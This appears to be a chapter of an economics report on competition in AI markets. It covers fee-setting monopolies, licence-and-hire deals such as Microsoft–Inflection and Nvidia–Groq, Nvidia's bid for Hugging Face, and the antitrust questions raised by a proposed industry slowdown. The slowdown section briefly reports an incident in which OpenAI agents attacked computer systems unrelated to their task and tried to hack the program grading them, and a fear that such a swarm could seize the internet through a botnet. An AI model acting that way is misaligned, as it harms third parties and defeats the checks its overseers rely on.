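The last column includes the value customers place on having more products to choose from. If the government caps the usage fee at 40, each product becomes a fifth cheaper. But the supplier can then add an access fee of $36,000, and more than a third of the firms close. In this simplified version, the loss of variety exactly cancels the benefit of lower prices. A ban on access fees has the opposite effect, because the supplier can raise the usage fee to 60. The government has to limit both fees or enable other suppliers to compete.

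The old method also becomes cheaper as AI spreads, because it uses unskilled workers, whose wages fall when other firms replace them. The supplier must therefore keep its fees low enough to stop firms from rehiring those workers.

The model fits a possible future better than it fits today's market for AI models, in which no lab has a monopoly. It fits the chip market more closely, because Athey and Scott Morton recognise that a bottleneck in one layer alone can raise prices for everyone further down the chain. In an earlier version of the paper, they say that open models can limit the power of the leading suppliers. They also acknowledge that if monopoly profit is the main reward for developing better AI, taking too much of it away could slow progress.

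The model treats AI as an import, with the profit going abroad. The effect on workers is similar if the profit goes to a small number of shareholders at home who spend little of it in the rest of the economy. However, the model leaves out taxes on those profits, which a government can collect much more easily from companies in its own country.

### Catherine Tucker's objection

The economist Catherine Tucker responded to the paper in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). In the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025), she said the danger depends on how AI companies make their money. To her, the worst outcome seemed to assume that everyone pays a monthly subscription whose price can keep rising.

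Tucker compared this with the Microsoft case of the 1990s. At the time, people feared that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a place in its browser's menu of "channels", and that only the biggest companies could afford one. The menu soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the internet instead. If advertising also pays for AI, users will not pay a monopoly price, and whether they lose anything will depend on how much they dislike the ads.

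Tucker is right that economists should not take subscriptions for granted. OpenAI and Google have since put advertisements in AI products, while Anthropic has not. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company's choice, for each answer, between showing an advertisement and leaving it out to attract paying subscribers.

However, Athey and Scott Morton focus mainly on AI that businesses buy to produce other things, which advertising is unlikely to fund. Tucker herself describes business purchases as a separate case, in which the outcome depends on competition among sellers of AI and among its buyers. Advertising also does not remove monopoly rent. Google's search monopoly cost users no money directly, but advertisers paid more and probably passed some of that cost on to their customers.

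In October 2025 she also saw little evidence of large network effects or economies of scale, and said predictions from two years earlier about how hard it would be to enter the market had been completely wrong. The number of close competitors a year later supports her on entry, but economies of scale are harder to dismiss because a lab must now spend billions to stay near the frontier. The podcast's host, Scott Wallsten, pointed out that, unlike most digital products, AI costs a significant amount each time someone uses it. This weakens the advantage of size, because a lab that doubles its users also needs many more chips.

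### Firms that use AI and firms that make it

AI could also change competition in the industries that use it, such as banking or retail. Large firms have more data and can spread the cost of adopting AI over more sales, but a small firm may now be able to buy abilities that once required a department. Evidence on these users is of little help in judging the profits of Nvidia or OpenAI.

*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study based on several firm-level datasets, distinguishes firms that adopt AI from firms that develop it. Firms that adopted non-generative AI showed no significant increase in market power. The evidence on generative AI is only descriptive, and it suggests opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already had strong capabilities. Among AI developers, patenting was associated with faster growth in markups, especially in information and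 communications technology. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated.

Firooz and colleagues, in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, use job advertisements to estimate how much American firms use AI. They compare growth in the AI-related share of advertisements in nearly 90 industries with changes in concentration among listed companies. Between 2010 and 2018, if that share grew by one standard deviation more in one industry than in another, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was 0.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

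In one model, AI affects concentration in two opposite ways. When AI gets cheaper, large firms that already use it become more efficient and take customers from others. But smaller firms also start to use it and win some of those customers back. The first effect is stronger until about 15 per cent of firms use AI, after which the second is stronger. About 18 per cent of American businesses used AI around the start of 2026, so under the model, concentration should fall as adoption continues.

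That prediction is fragile because the model, fitted to the American economy, gives an adoption rate of 15.2 per cent, almost exactly at the turning point, and surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI. The disappearance of the earlier link with concentration is firmer evidence, though it is a correlation and may have other causes.

Markups, by contrast, grew faster in industries with more AI hiring in both periods, by about 5 per cent for each standard deviation of AI hiring in the first and 4 per cent in the second. But Firooz and colleagues also infer markups from the cost of goods sold, so some of this growth may reflect automation instead of market power.

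Their model also cannot show whether AI makers will earn lasting rents, because it rules out such rents by assuming that new AI companies keep entering until profits just cover the cost of entry.

Measuring AI adoption by job advertisements may also mix firms that use AI with firms that make it. A bank that hires engineers to detect fraud with AI and a software company that hires them to build AI products for sale both count as adopters. This could help explain why the San Francisco study finds a link between AI and markups, while the OECD finds one among firms that patent AI but not among firms that use non-generative AI.

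## Purchases, partnerships and licence-and-hire deals in AI

Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have spent part of their profits on deals with younger AI companies. They have bought some and invested in others that rent computing power from them. They have also made licence-and-hire deals, in which a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Any of these deals can bring a good product to more people or remove a future rival, but merger law treats the three types very differently.

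### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Microsoft made the best-documented deal of this kind in March 2024 with Inflection, a two-year-old company with its own AI models and a chatbot called Pi. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal and lists its parts in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff. Two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, became chief executive and chief scientist of Microsoft AI. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. In return for a separate payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.

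Inflection still owned its products and technology but had lost most of the people who understood them, so Microsoft agreed to lend some of those employees back temporarily to provide technical support. A new chief executive turned the company towards business customers, and five months after the deal Inflection announced a limit on free use of Pi.

Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, the maker of an AI coding tool. It paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, along with a co-founder and some of the researchers. About 250 people stayed at Windsurf. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including its product and customers.

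### Who gets the money

In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays the start-up a fee, which the start-up can pass on to its shareholders, and separately pays the people it hires. Suppose a buyer will spend $1 billion on a start-up. Investors own 60 per cent of the shares, the founder 20 per cent, the engineers the buyer wants 10 per cent and the other staff 10 per cent. In a licence-and-hire deal, the fee is $600 million and the remaining $400 million goes to the people the buyer hires, as pay and shares.

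| Who receives it | Ordinary purchase ($m) | Licence-and-hire deal ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 600 | 360 |
| Founder | 200 | 120 + 150 = 270 |
| Engineers who move | 100 | 60 + 250 = 310 |
| Staff who stay | 100 | 60 |

Investors have limited power to resist these deals, because employees can resign without their consent and an AI company without its researchers may be worth little. The licence fee partly buys the investors' goodwill, which the founder may need again for a later company. The CMA did not publish what Microsoft paid, but the press reported at the time that the licence cost about $620 million and that Inflection's investors would get back slightly more than they had put in.

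The staff who stay are in the weakest position. When Cognition bought Windsurf, it gave all the remaining employees a share of the money, but they could not have counted on a second buyer. If engineers come to expect that founders may leave without them, they will ask for higher salaries in place of shares, and start-ups will become more expensive to run.

### Why these deals can escape merger review

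Companies must notify the US government of large purchases of shares or assets. A non-exclusive licence generally does not count as buying an asset, because the owner can still license the technology to others. Hiring people does not count either. The authorities can still sue afterwards, but a court cannot order engineers to return to their old employer.

Companies also have an innocent reason to prefer this structure. A merger review can take a year or more, and by then an AI start-up's best model may be out of date.

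British law gives the CMA wider jurisdiction, because it covers any deal that brings two "enterprises" under common control, and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", as any company does when it recruits. The employees had resigned one by one, no minimum number had to accept job offers, and Inflection remained free to sell its technology to anyone.

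The CMA decided that Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring similar people separately, because the team arrived with shared knowledge, existing projects and established ways of working, and carried on with its plans for consumer AI. AI technology becomes obsolete quickly unless somebody keeps developing it, so the CMA considered the team the core of the business. It said that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could count as a merger even without the licence. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had never before considered this kind of hiring in practice.

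The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi had few users, had struggled to keep them, and had features that competitors could easily copy. The CMA's argument that this was a merger is convincing when nearly everyone moves, but it leaves open whether hiring only the ten best of 70 researchers would also count as one, even though those ten might matter more to competition than the other 60.

### Nvidia and Groq

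Nvidia made a much larger deal in December 2025 with Groq, a start-up that designs inference chips. It licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives for $20 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, went to Nvidia, but Groq continued as a separate company with a cloud service. Gizmodo nevertheless counts the deal as Nvidia's largest acquisition, and economically it looks like an acquisition.

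Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier. Nvidia may have paid so much more because it could sell Groq's designs to far more customers, or because it wanted to prevent a rival from growing. The second motive would not require Groq to be a serious threat. At its latest rate, Nvidia makes about $310 billion a year in operating profit. If an independent Groq would have permanently reduced that profit by 1 per cent, preventing the loss would be worth about $31 billion at a 10 per cent discount rate.

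Groq is a harder case than Inflection because Nvidia already dominates AI chips and Groq competed with it directly. Stan reports that the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid a merger review. The motive matters because American rules disregard a deal structure that companies adopt to avoid notifying regulators.

鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, other chip companies could lose sales even if their products were better, as rival ad servers did when Google tied its ad exchange to its own ad server. The question also suggests that Nvidia is selling Groq's technology and did not buy it to keep it off the market. If so, this would not be a killer acquisition, and any harm would come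 from the loss of an independent competitor.

### Hiring a team to keep it from a rival

A company may also hire people it will use poorly. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025), in *Startup Acquisitions*, call this talent hoarding. In their model, two firms compete while a start-up works in an unrelated market, so buying it would not remove a competitor. The firm that finds the start-up first learns whether the team would be a good or bad fit for its own business, but not how well the team would suit its rival.

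Suppose two firms face the demand curve from the first section, and each has a cost of 40 and earns 400. A team that fits well cuts its new employer's cost to 25, which raises that firm's profit to 900 and reduces its rival's to 225. A team that fits badly cuts the cost only to 37, so its employer earns 484 and the rival 361. The founder can earn 120 by staying independent and will sell for that amount.

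A firm that the team fits badly would gain 84 from the hire and pay 120, so the deal loses 36 in itself. But if the firm does nothing and the rival turns out to be a good fit, the rival will hire the team and the first firm will lose 175. It should therefore hire the team if

chance that the rival is a good fit > (price − own gain)/(loss if the rival hires them) = 36/175, or about 21 per cent.

A firm has no motive to hoard a team if it has no rivals and no prospect of any, because nobody else could use the team against it. The motive is also weak in a market with many firms, where one competitor's improvement reduces each of the others' profits only slightly. However, hoarding can be more common with three firms than with two, because the team might suit the third firm. A dominant firm with a smaller challenger has the strongest motive, because it has more profit to lose.

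### What hoarding costs customers and founders

The start-up's own customers lose their product when the team leaves. Suppose they valued it at 100 more than they paid. Without a deal, consumer surplus is 900, which is this 100 plus the 800 that the two firms' customers receive. It rises to about 1,013 if the team joins a firm it fits well, because that firm's lower cost reduces prices, and falls to about 841 if the team joins a firm it fits badly.

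| Chance that a firm is a good fit | Who hires the team | Average consumer surplus | If the law bans such deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Only a firm that it fits well | 921 | 900 |
| 30% | The first firm to find it | 892 | 900 |
| 60% | The first firm to find it | 944 | 900 |

A ban helps customers only in the middle row, where good fits are neither rare nor common. Firms do not hoard talent when good fits are rare, and most hires are useful when good fits are common. Regulators would need to know how well a team will fit before it starts work, and even its new employer may misjudge that.

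Hoarding people can be worse than hoarding patents. A firm that buys a patent it cannot use well can license it to a rival that can, and both gain. It cannot do the same with an engineer, because it does not own her. If the start-up also has valuable technology, the buyer may be able to resell it, which makes hoarding the team cheaper.

In the basic model the founder gains nothing from being hoarded, because the first firm offers only the 120 she could earn anyway. She does better if both firms know about her. If one is well matched to the team and the other badly matched, the badly matched firm would pay up to 259 to stop its rival from getting the team, and the well matched one would pay more than that. An auction would more than double her price and send the team to the firm where it is most useful. Hoarding also becomes too expensive if the founder can bargain for a large share of the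 gain.

Benkert and colleagues cite evidence that people who join a company when it buys their employer leave more often than ordinary recruits. They also suggest that hoarding made the technology layoffs of 2022 larger, but they do not measure how common hoarding is. The departures and the layoffs both fit the model, but start-up engineers may dislike large companies, and higher interest rates also led to layoffs. The model best describes small, little-known teams. More than half of the start-ups in a Federal Trade Commission study of smaller purchases by five large technology companies had fewer than ten employees. The model explains the Inflection and Groq deals poorly because every large AI company already knew about both firms.

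An incumbent can also buy a minority stake that lets it block a sale to its rival. In the model, this wastes less talent than hiring the team and closing the start-up, but firms do it in more cases because it costs less.

### The cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion in total by 2025. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and could use OpenAI's models in its own products. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. It became Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips. Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic by early 2025 and also rents it computing power.

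Staff at the Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such contracts required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. This lets a cloud company pay more for shares than an ordinary investor. Suppose it invests $4 billion and the lab spends $3 billion of that on computing, which costs the cloud company $1.8 billion to supply. The shares have then really cost it $2.8 billion, while a venture fund would have to pay the full $4 billion. (If the cloud company could have rented the same computers to someone else, it saves nothing.)

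The labs have since gained more freedom to choose their cloud suppliers. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for the first chance to supply any new computing capacity OpenAI needed. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within days OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft promised to invest in Anthropic. Anthropic then had deals with all three of the largest cloud companies.

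The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since its first investment in 2019, and for that reason the CMA had treated ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products in the Inflection case. But this existing influence was not a new merger, and the CMA did not find that it had since grown into control. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that important terms of the partnership changed during the inquiry, perhaps partly because of it. According to Weil, the CMA also found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, mainly because their computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive.

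### Did the partnerships create rivals or tie them down?

The argument that the partnerships created rivals is strong, because few other investors would have paid to train frontier models so early. Microsoft's money helped OpenAI challenge Google in search, where Google's contracts had kept rivals out for years. The Justice Department had proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped the idea in March 2025 because it feared unintended consequences in the AI market.

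The partnerships may also have kept the labs from threatening their backers. A lab that depends on one company's computers cannot easily start a rival cloud or refuse to share its models. Ownership can weaken competition even without this dependence. Court documents from 2025 put Google's share of Anthropic at about 14 per cent. If a better Google product took $100 of profit from Anthropic, Google's stake would lose about $14 in value. This loss is a small deterrent to competing with Anthropic, and Google does not face it when it takes customers from OpenAI.

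By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling models that compete with those of their backers, which favours the first view. But they are the two labs that grew large enough to renegotiate, and a smaller lab with one supplier and no famous product may have to accept the terms that OpenAI escaped. Nobody knows how many labs would have found other investors or settled for cheaper models if cloud companies had not funded them.

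Exclusivity seems to have been the most harmful term of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and the easiest to remove. OpenAI kept growing after exclusivity ended, so the partnership did not need permanent exclusivity to work. But Microsoft might have invested less in 2019 without that term.

### Nvidia's bid for Hugging Face

Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 18 million users, serves 200,000 companies and hosts over 3 million models, according to Fortune (2026). 方 (2026) reports in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that shareholders will receive $11.9 billion and staff will receive up to $1 billion in shares as an incentive to stay. Nvidia was already a shareholder, having joined a funding round in 2023 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for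 $12.9BN, says report*, 2026).

Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million, but it does not need the website to make money. At its latest profit margin, Nvidia could earn 10 per cent a year on the price by raising its total sales by less than half a per cent. It could do this by helping more people use open models, most of which would run on its chips, or by winning customers who would otherwise buy from AMD or Google.

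Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to the whole industry and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. The first promise is easy to believe, because Nvidia gains from a large supply of cheap models. In the last section's example, a company that controlled chips earned twice as much when no lab controlled the models.

Nvidia may be less neutral between chips, because it gains when developers choose its own. It could keep its promise and still steer them, for example by making new models run well on its chips first or showing its own services at the top of a page. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) identifies such steering as the main thing to watch. The article also quotes an analyst who thinks Hugging Face needed a richer owner to grow. But Fortune reports that the company was close to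 profitable, which suggests it could have survived alone.

Hugging Face's executives had said in January that its strength came from neutrality, according to Gizmodo. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (HotHardware's *It's Official*). Developers who stop trusting the site can move their models elsewhere, which gives Nvidia some reason to keep it neutral, although network effects make it harder for them to leave.

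### The Justice Department's questions

The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to the Reuters report that Stan describes. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not these questions (EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026)). The questions accompany a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. That investigation also covers Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps customers get more work out of their AI chips, and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules jobs on supercomputers.

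By late October the department had not publicly challenged the purchase or announced a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review. On 1 December Bologa described the inquiry as still under way. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Because this is an ordinary acquisition, the department can go to court before the companies combine, which it did not do with Groq.

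Officials could make a promise of neutrality a condition of approval. They would then have to detect small changes in how the website ranks and tests software. Judge Brinkema accepted a similar problem when she left Google in charge of its ad exchange. A ban would avoid that work, but developers would lose any improvements to the site that Nvidia's money could fund.

### The EU's thresholds and the Run:ai case

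The European Commission may have no power to review the purchase of Hugging Face. It can normally review a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales of more than €250 million, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is well below that. Hugging Face gives most of its service away, so its sales are a poor measure of its importance. Ten civil society groups have asked European competition authorities to investigate. They fear that Europe would replace its dependence on a few companies' models with dependence on Nvidia's chips.

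Run:ai also fell below the threshold, but the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of it in 2024 because Italy used a national power to examine small deals and referred the case. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions, but Nvidia went to court, arguing that it should not have needed approval. EU judges are due to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia loses, a country with similar powers could refer the Hugging Face purchase to the Commission too. If it wins, such referrals may no longer be possible, and national authorities would probably handle any European review.

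## Seeking advantage through government: AI rules, exemptions and lawsuits

A company that cannot buy a rival can still try to restrain it through the government, for example by lobbying for a law that makes competing more expensive or by suing it under antitrust law. In September 2026 the leading AI companies instead asked for permission to slow down together, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid.

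### How a safety rule can raise a large company's profit

Suppose a new rule requires every AI company to write risk reports and pay for an outside audit. Complying costs $1 million a year, whatever the company's size. Before the rule, both companies in the table made a profit of 8 per cent of revenue.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Cost of the rule as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
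| Profit before the rule | $0.8 million | $800 million |
| Profit after the rule | −$0.2 million | $799 million |

If 20 small companies close and half of their business moves to the large one, its sales rise by $100 million. Serving the extra customers costs it little, so perhaps $50 million of this is profit. The large company would therefore be willing to spend up to $49 million a year lobbying for a rule that it must also obey.

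Legislators can avoid much of this effect by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. Compliance is also cheap compared with training a frontier model. Audits costing $20 million would add only about 0.3 per cent to the expenses of a lab that spends $6 billion a year on training. Exempting a start-up from the audits would not help it compete if it could not raise the $6 billion. The danger is greater when rules written for frontier labs also apply to companies that adapt an open model for schools or hospitals.

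A company that must follow different rules in several states pays the fixed cost of compliance several times. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives this as the reason for a December 2025 executive order against varying state AI laws. Small companies would gain most from a single set of rules. But lobbying against regulation can be rent-seeking too, because if a weak national law replaces strict state ones, large companies also save what they would have spent on preventing harm to other people.

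### When a rule that helps incumbents is still worth having

The economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers could both support a law closing liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists object to drinking, and the bootleggers would face no legal competition that day. *Antitrust Basics*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses his example to warn that companies can hide behind people with better motives. The warning is fair, but the fact that bootleggers profit from the law does not show that the Baptists are wrong about Sunday drinking.

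Each of the 20 small companies earned $0.8 million, and its customers might have received another $1 million in surplus. If each company has a 1 per cent annual chance of causing an accident that costs other people $200 million, its expected harm is $2 million, more than the $1.8 million it contributes. Society is then better off without these companies, even though the large company profits when they close. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $0.2 million and the rule does more damage than it prevents. The large company gains the same amount in both cases, so we cannot tell from its gain whether the rule is justified.

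Accident rates would be the most direct evidence, but catastrophic accidents are too rare to count. The details of what a company asks for offer partial evidence instead. A company that cares mainly about safety should accept an exemption for small competitors that pose little danger, and should be willing to follow the rule before its rivals have to. Once a rule is in force, a fall in incidents per model would support the safety argument. If incidents continued as before while prices rose and fewer companies entered the market, the rule would look more like a barrier to entry.

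### The companies' case for slowing down together

By June 2026, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fuller proposal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions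 of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei said this would give companies time to make their models safe and evaluators time to check, without halting training.

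The case for coordination is that a lab that slows down alone loses customers to labs that don't, and makes the world only slightly safer. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier labs also signed a letter in favour of being able to pace development. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so support from outside the industry is more informative. On 4 September, before Amodei's essay, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

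### The charge of "moat-digging"

The Trump administration called AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company's profits from competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

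The suspicion has a sound economic basis, because a joint slowdown can be profitable even if it makes nobody safer. In the earlier example of two labs that each spend $6 billion a year on training, the smaller one loses $3 billion a year and the larger one makes $6 billion. If they agree to halve that spending, each saves $3 billion a year, so the smaller lab breaks even and the larger makes $9 billion. Customers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. Neither lab would make this cut alone, because its customers would leave for the better model.

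A slowdown in AI development may most benefit the company that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge more harshly.

Anthropic has done some of what a sincere company would do. It committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and had begun working with evaluators by November. This is modest evidence of sincerity, because letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include testing, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A public law would be better than a private agreement in one respect, since the companies would not choose the limit.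 It could still preserve the leader's advantage if it slowed the laggards as much as the leader.

The administration's objections do not fit together well. Huamani reports that President Trump also said strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", but regulation that worked as a moat would protect them from competitors. His adviser David Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation and medicine are good examples, though both are also hard to enter.

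### Can competition itself make AI safer?

The EU's competition chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, but also voiced concern about the need to regulate them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. There are good reasons to think competition reduces risk, since customers can leave a company whose models behave badly, and a fault in one model does less damage if the world does not depend on it. Amodei also relies on competition when he says that recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices and that other companies then adopt those practices to attract staff.

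But a bank choosing an AI agent has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to attack somebody else's computers. Competition does more to reduce faults that hurt the buyer than faults that hurt strangers. The incident that alarmed Amodei involved a fault that hurts strangers, so this objection does not defeat his case for some common limit. How strict the limit should be and who should set it are separate questions.

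### The subscribers' lawsuit

The companies' public agreement soon led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege an illegal pact to shortchange paying customers, according to Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argue a slowdown would reduce what subscribers get for their money, and that the companies largely arranged it on the day of Amodei's essay.

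The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, and such an objection would have little chance in court. In the *Noerr* case of 1961, the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt truckers, because the Sherman Act does not forbid attempts to influence legislation. AI companies may therefore ask the government to impose a slowdown, but they take a legal risk if they agree on one among themselves. Safety is a poor defence for a private agreement. In 1978 the Court rejected that defence when a society of engineers argued that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous structures.

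The alleged agreement is the weakest part of the subscribers' case, because executives can praise an essay in public without promising one another anything. The subscribers would also have to show that they received worse models as a result. Still, if a slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less, triple damages for 10 million subscribers would come to $360 million a year.

### How narrow could an exemption be?

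Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Law360 describes the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Senators had tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety.

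*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) examines three antitrust dangers of cooperation between labs: restricting output, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information. It also surveys legal safe harbours that could permit useful cooperation. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the US antitrust agencies that the main question about any collaboration is whether it is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation.

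By that test, labs should be able to share accident reports and methods for testing models. Congress passed a similar antitrust exemption in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. Labs should not be able to share release dates, prices or the size of training runs, because they could use that information to restrict competition. An agreement on how fast to improve models would itself restrict output, so it would need an explicit exemption or a law that sets the pace.

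Even *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), which calls the request for an exemption a ruse, proposes its own way to structure safety discussions. An exemption that covers only named subjects, requires a government official to attend and expires after two years would be of little use to a cartel. If a company refused those terms, critics would have better evidence than they have now that the request is a ruse.

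### Money for lobbying and elections

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively the year before. Meta reported about $26 million, which covers all its business, including social media. Nvidia now earns $3 million in operating profit roughly every five minutes, so the labs' lobbying budgets are tiny compared with what AI policy could be worth to the industry. This is consistent with the earlier contest model, in which spending can be low even when the prize is large.

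Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's own proposals on model testing and job losses.

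AI companies and their backers are therefore funding opposite sides of the same argument, which is evidence against the idea that the whole industry is working together to keep out competitors. Each side could still be seeking rules that suit its own business rather than the public. The Colorado Attorney General's *2026 ABA Antitrust Spring Meeting* (2026), a speech to antitrust lawyers, warned that allowing companies to build monopoly power through political influence threatens democracy as well as innovation.

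### What the White House accord asks for

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

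*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start".

Because the accord is voluntary, it does not directly keep anyone out of the market. It could become a barrier if large customers refused to buy from companies that had not signed, or if the government made it compulsory, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says Washington is considering. If the controls and audits cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but 20 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. Qualified auditors may also be scarce, and the six signatories will be hiring them at the same time.

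Any binding standards that follow will matter more than the accord. If they apply only to models above a certain level of capability, they will have little effect on a small company with a modest product. If the signatories help to base the standards on their own procedures, competitors with different but equally safe methods may have to change them.

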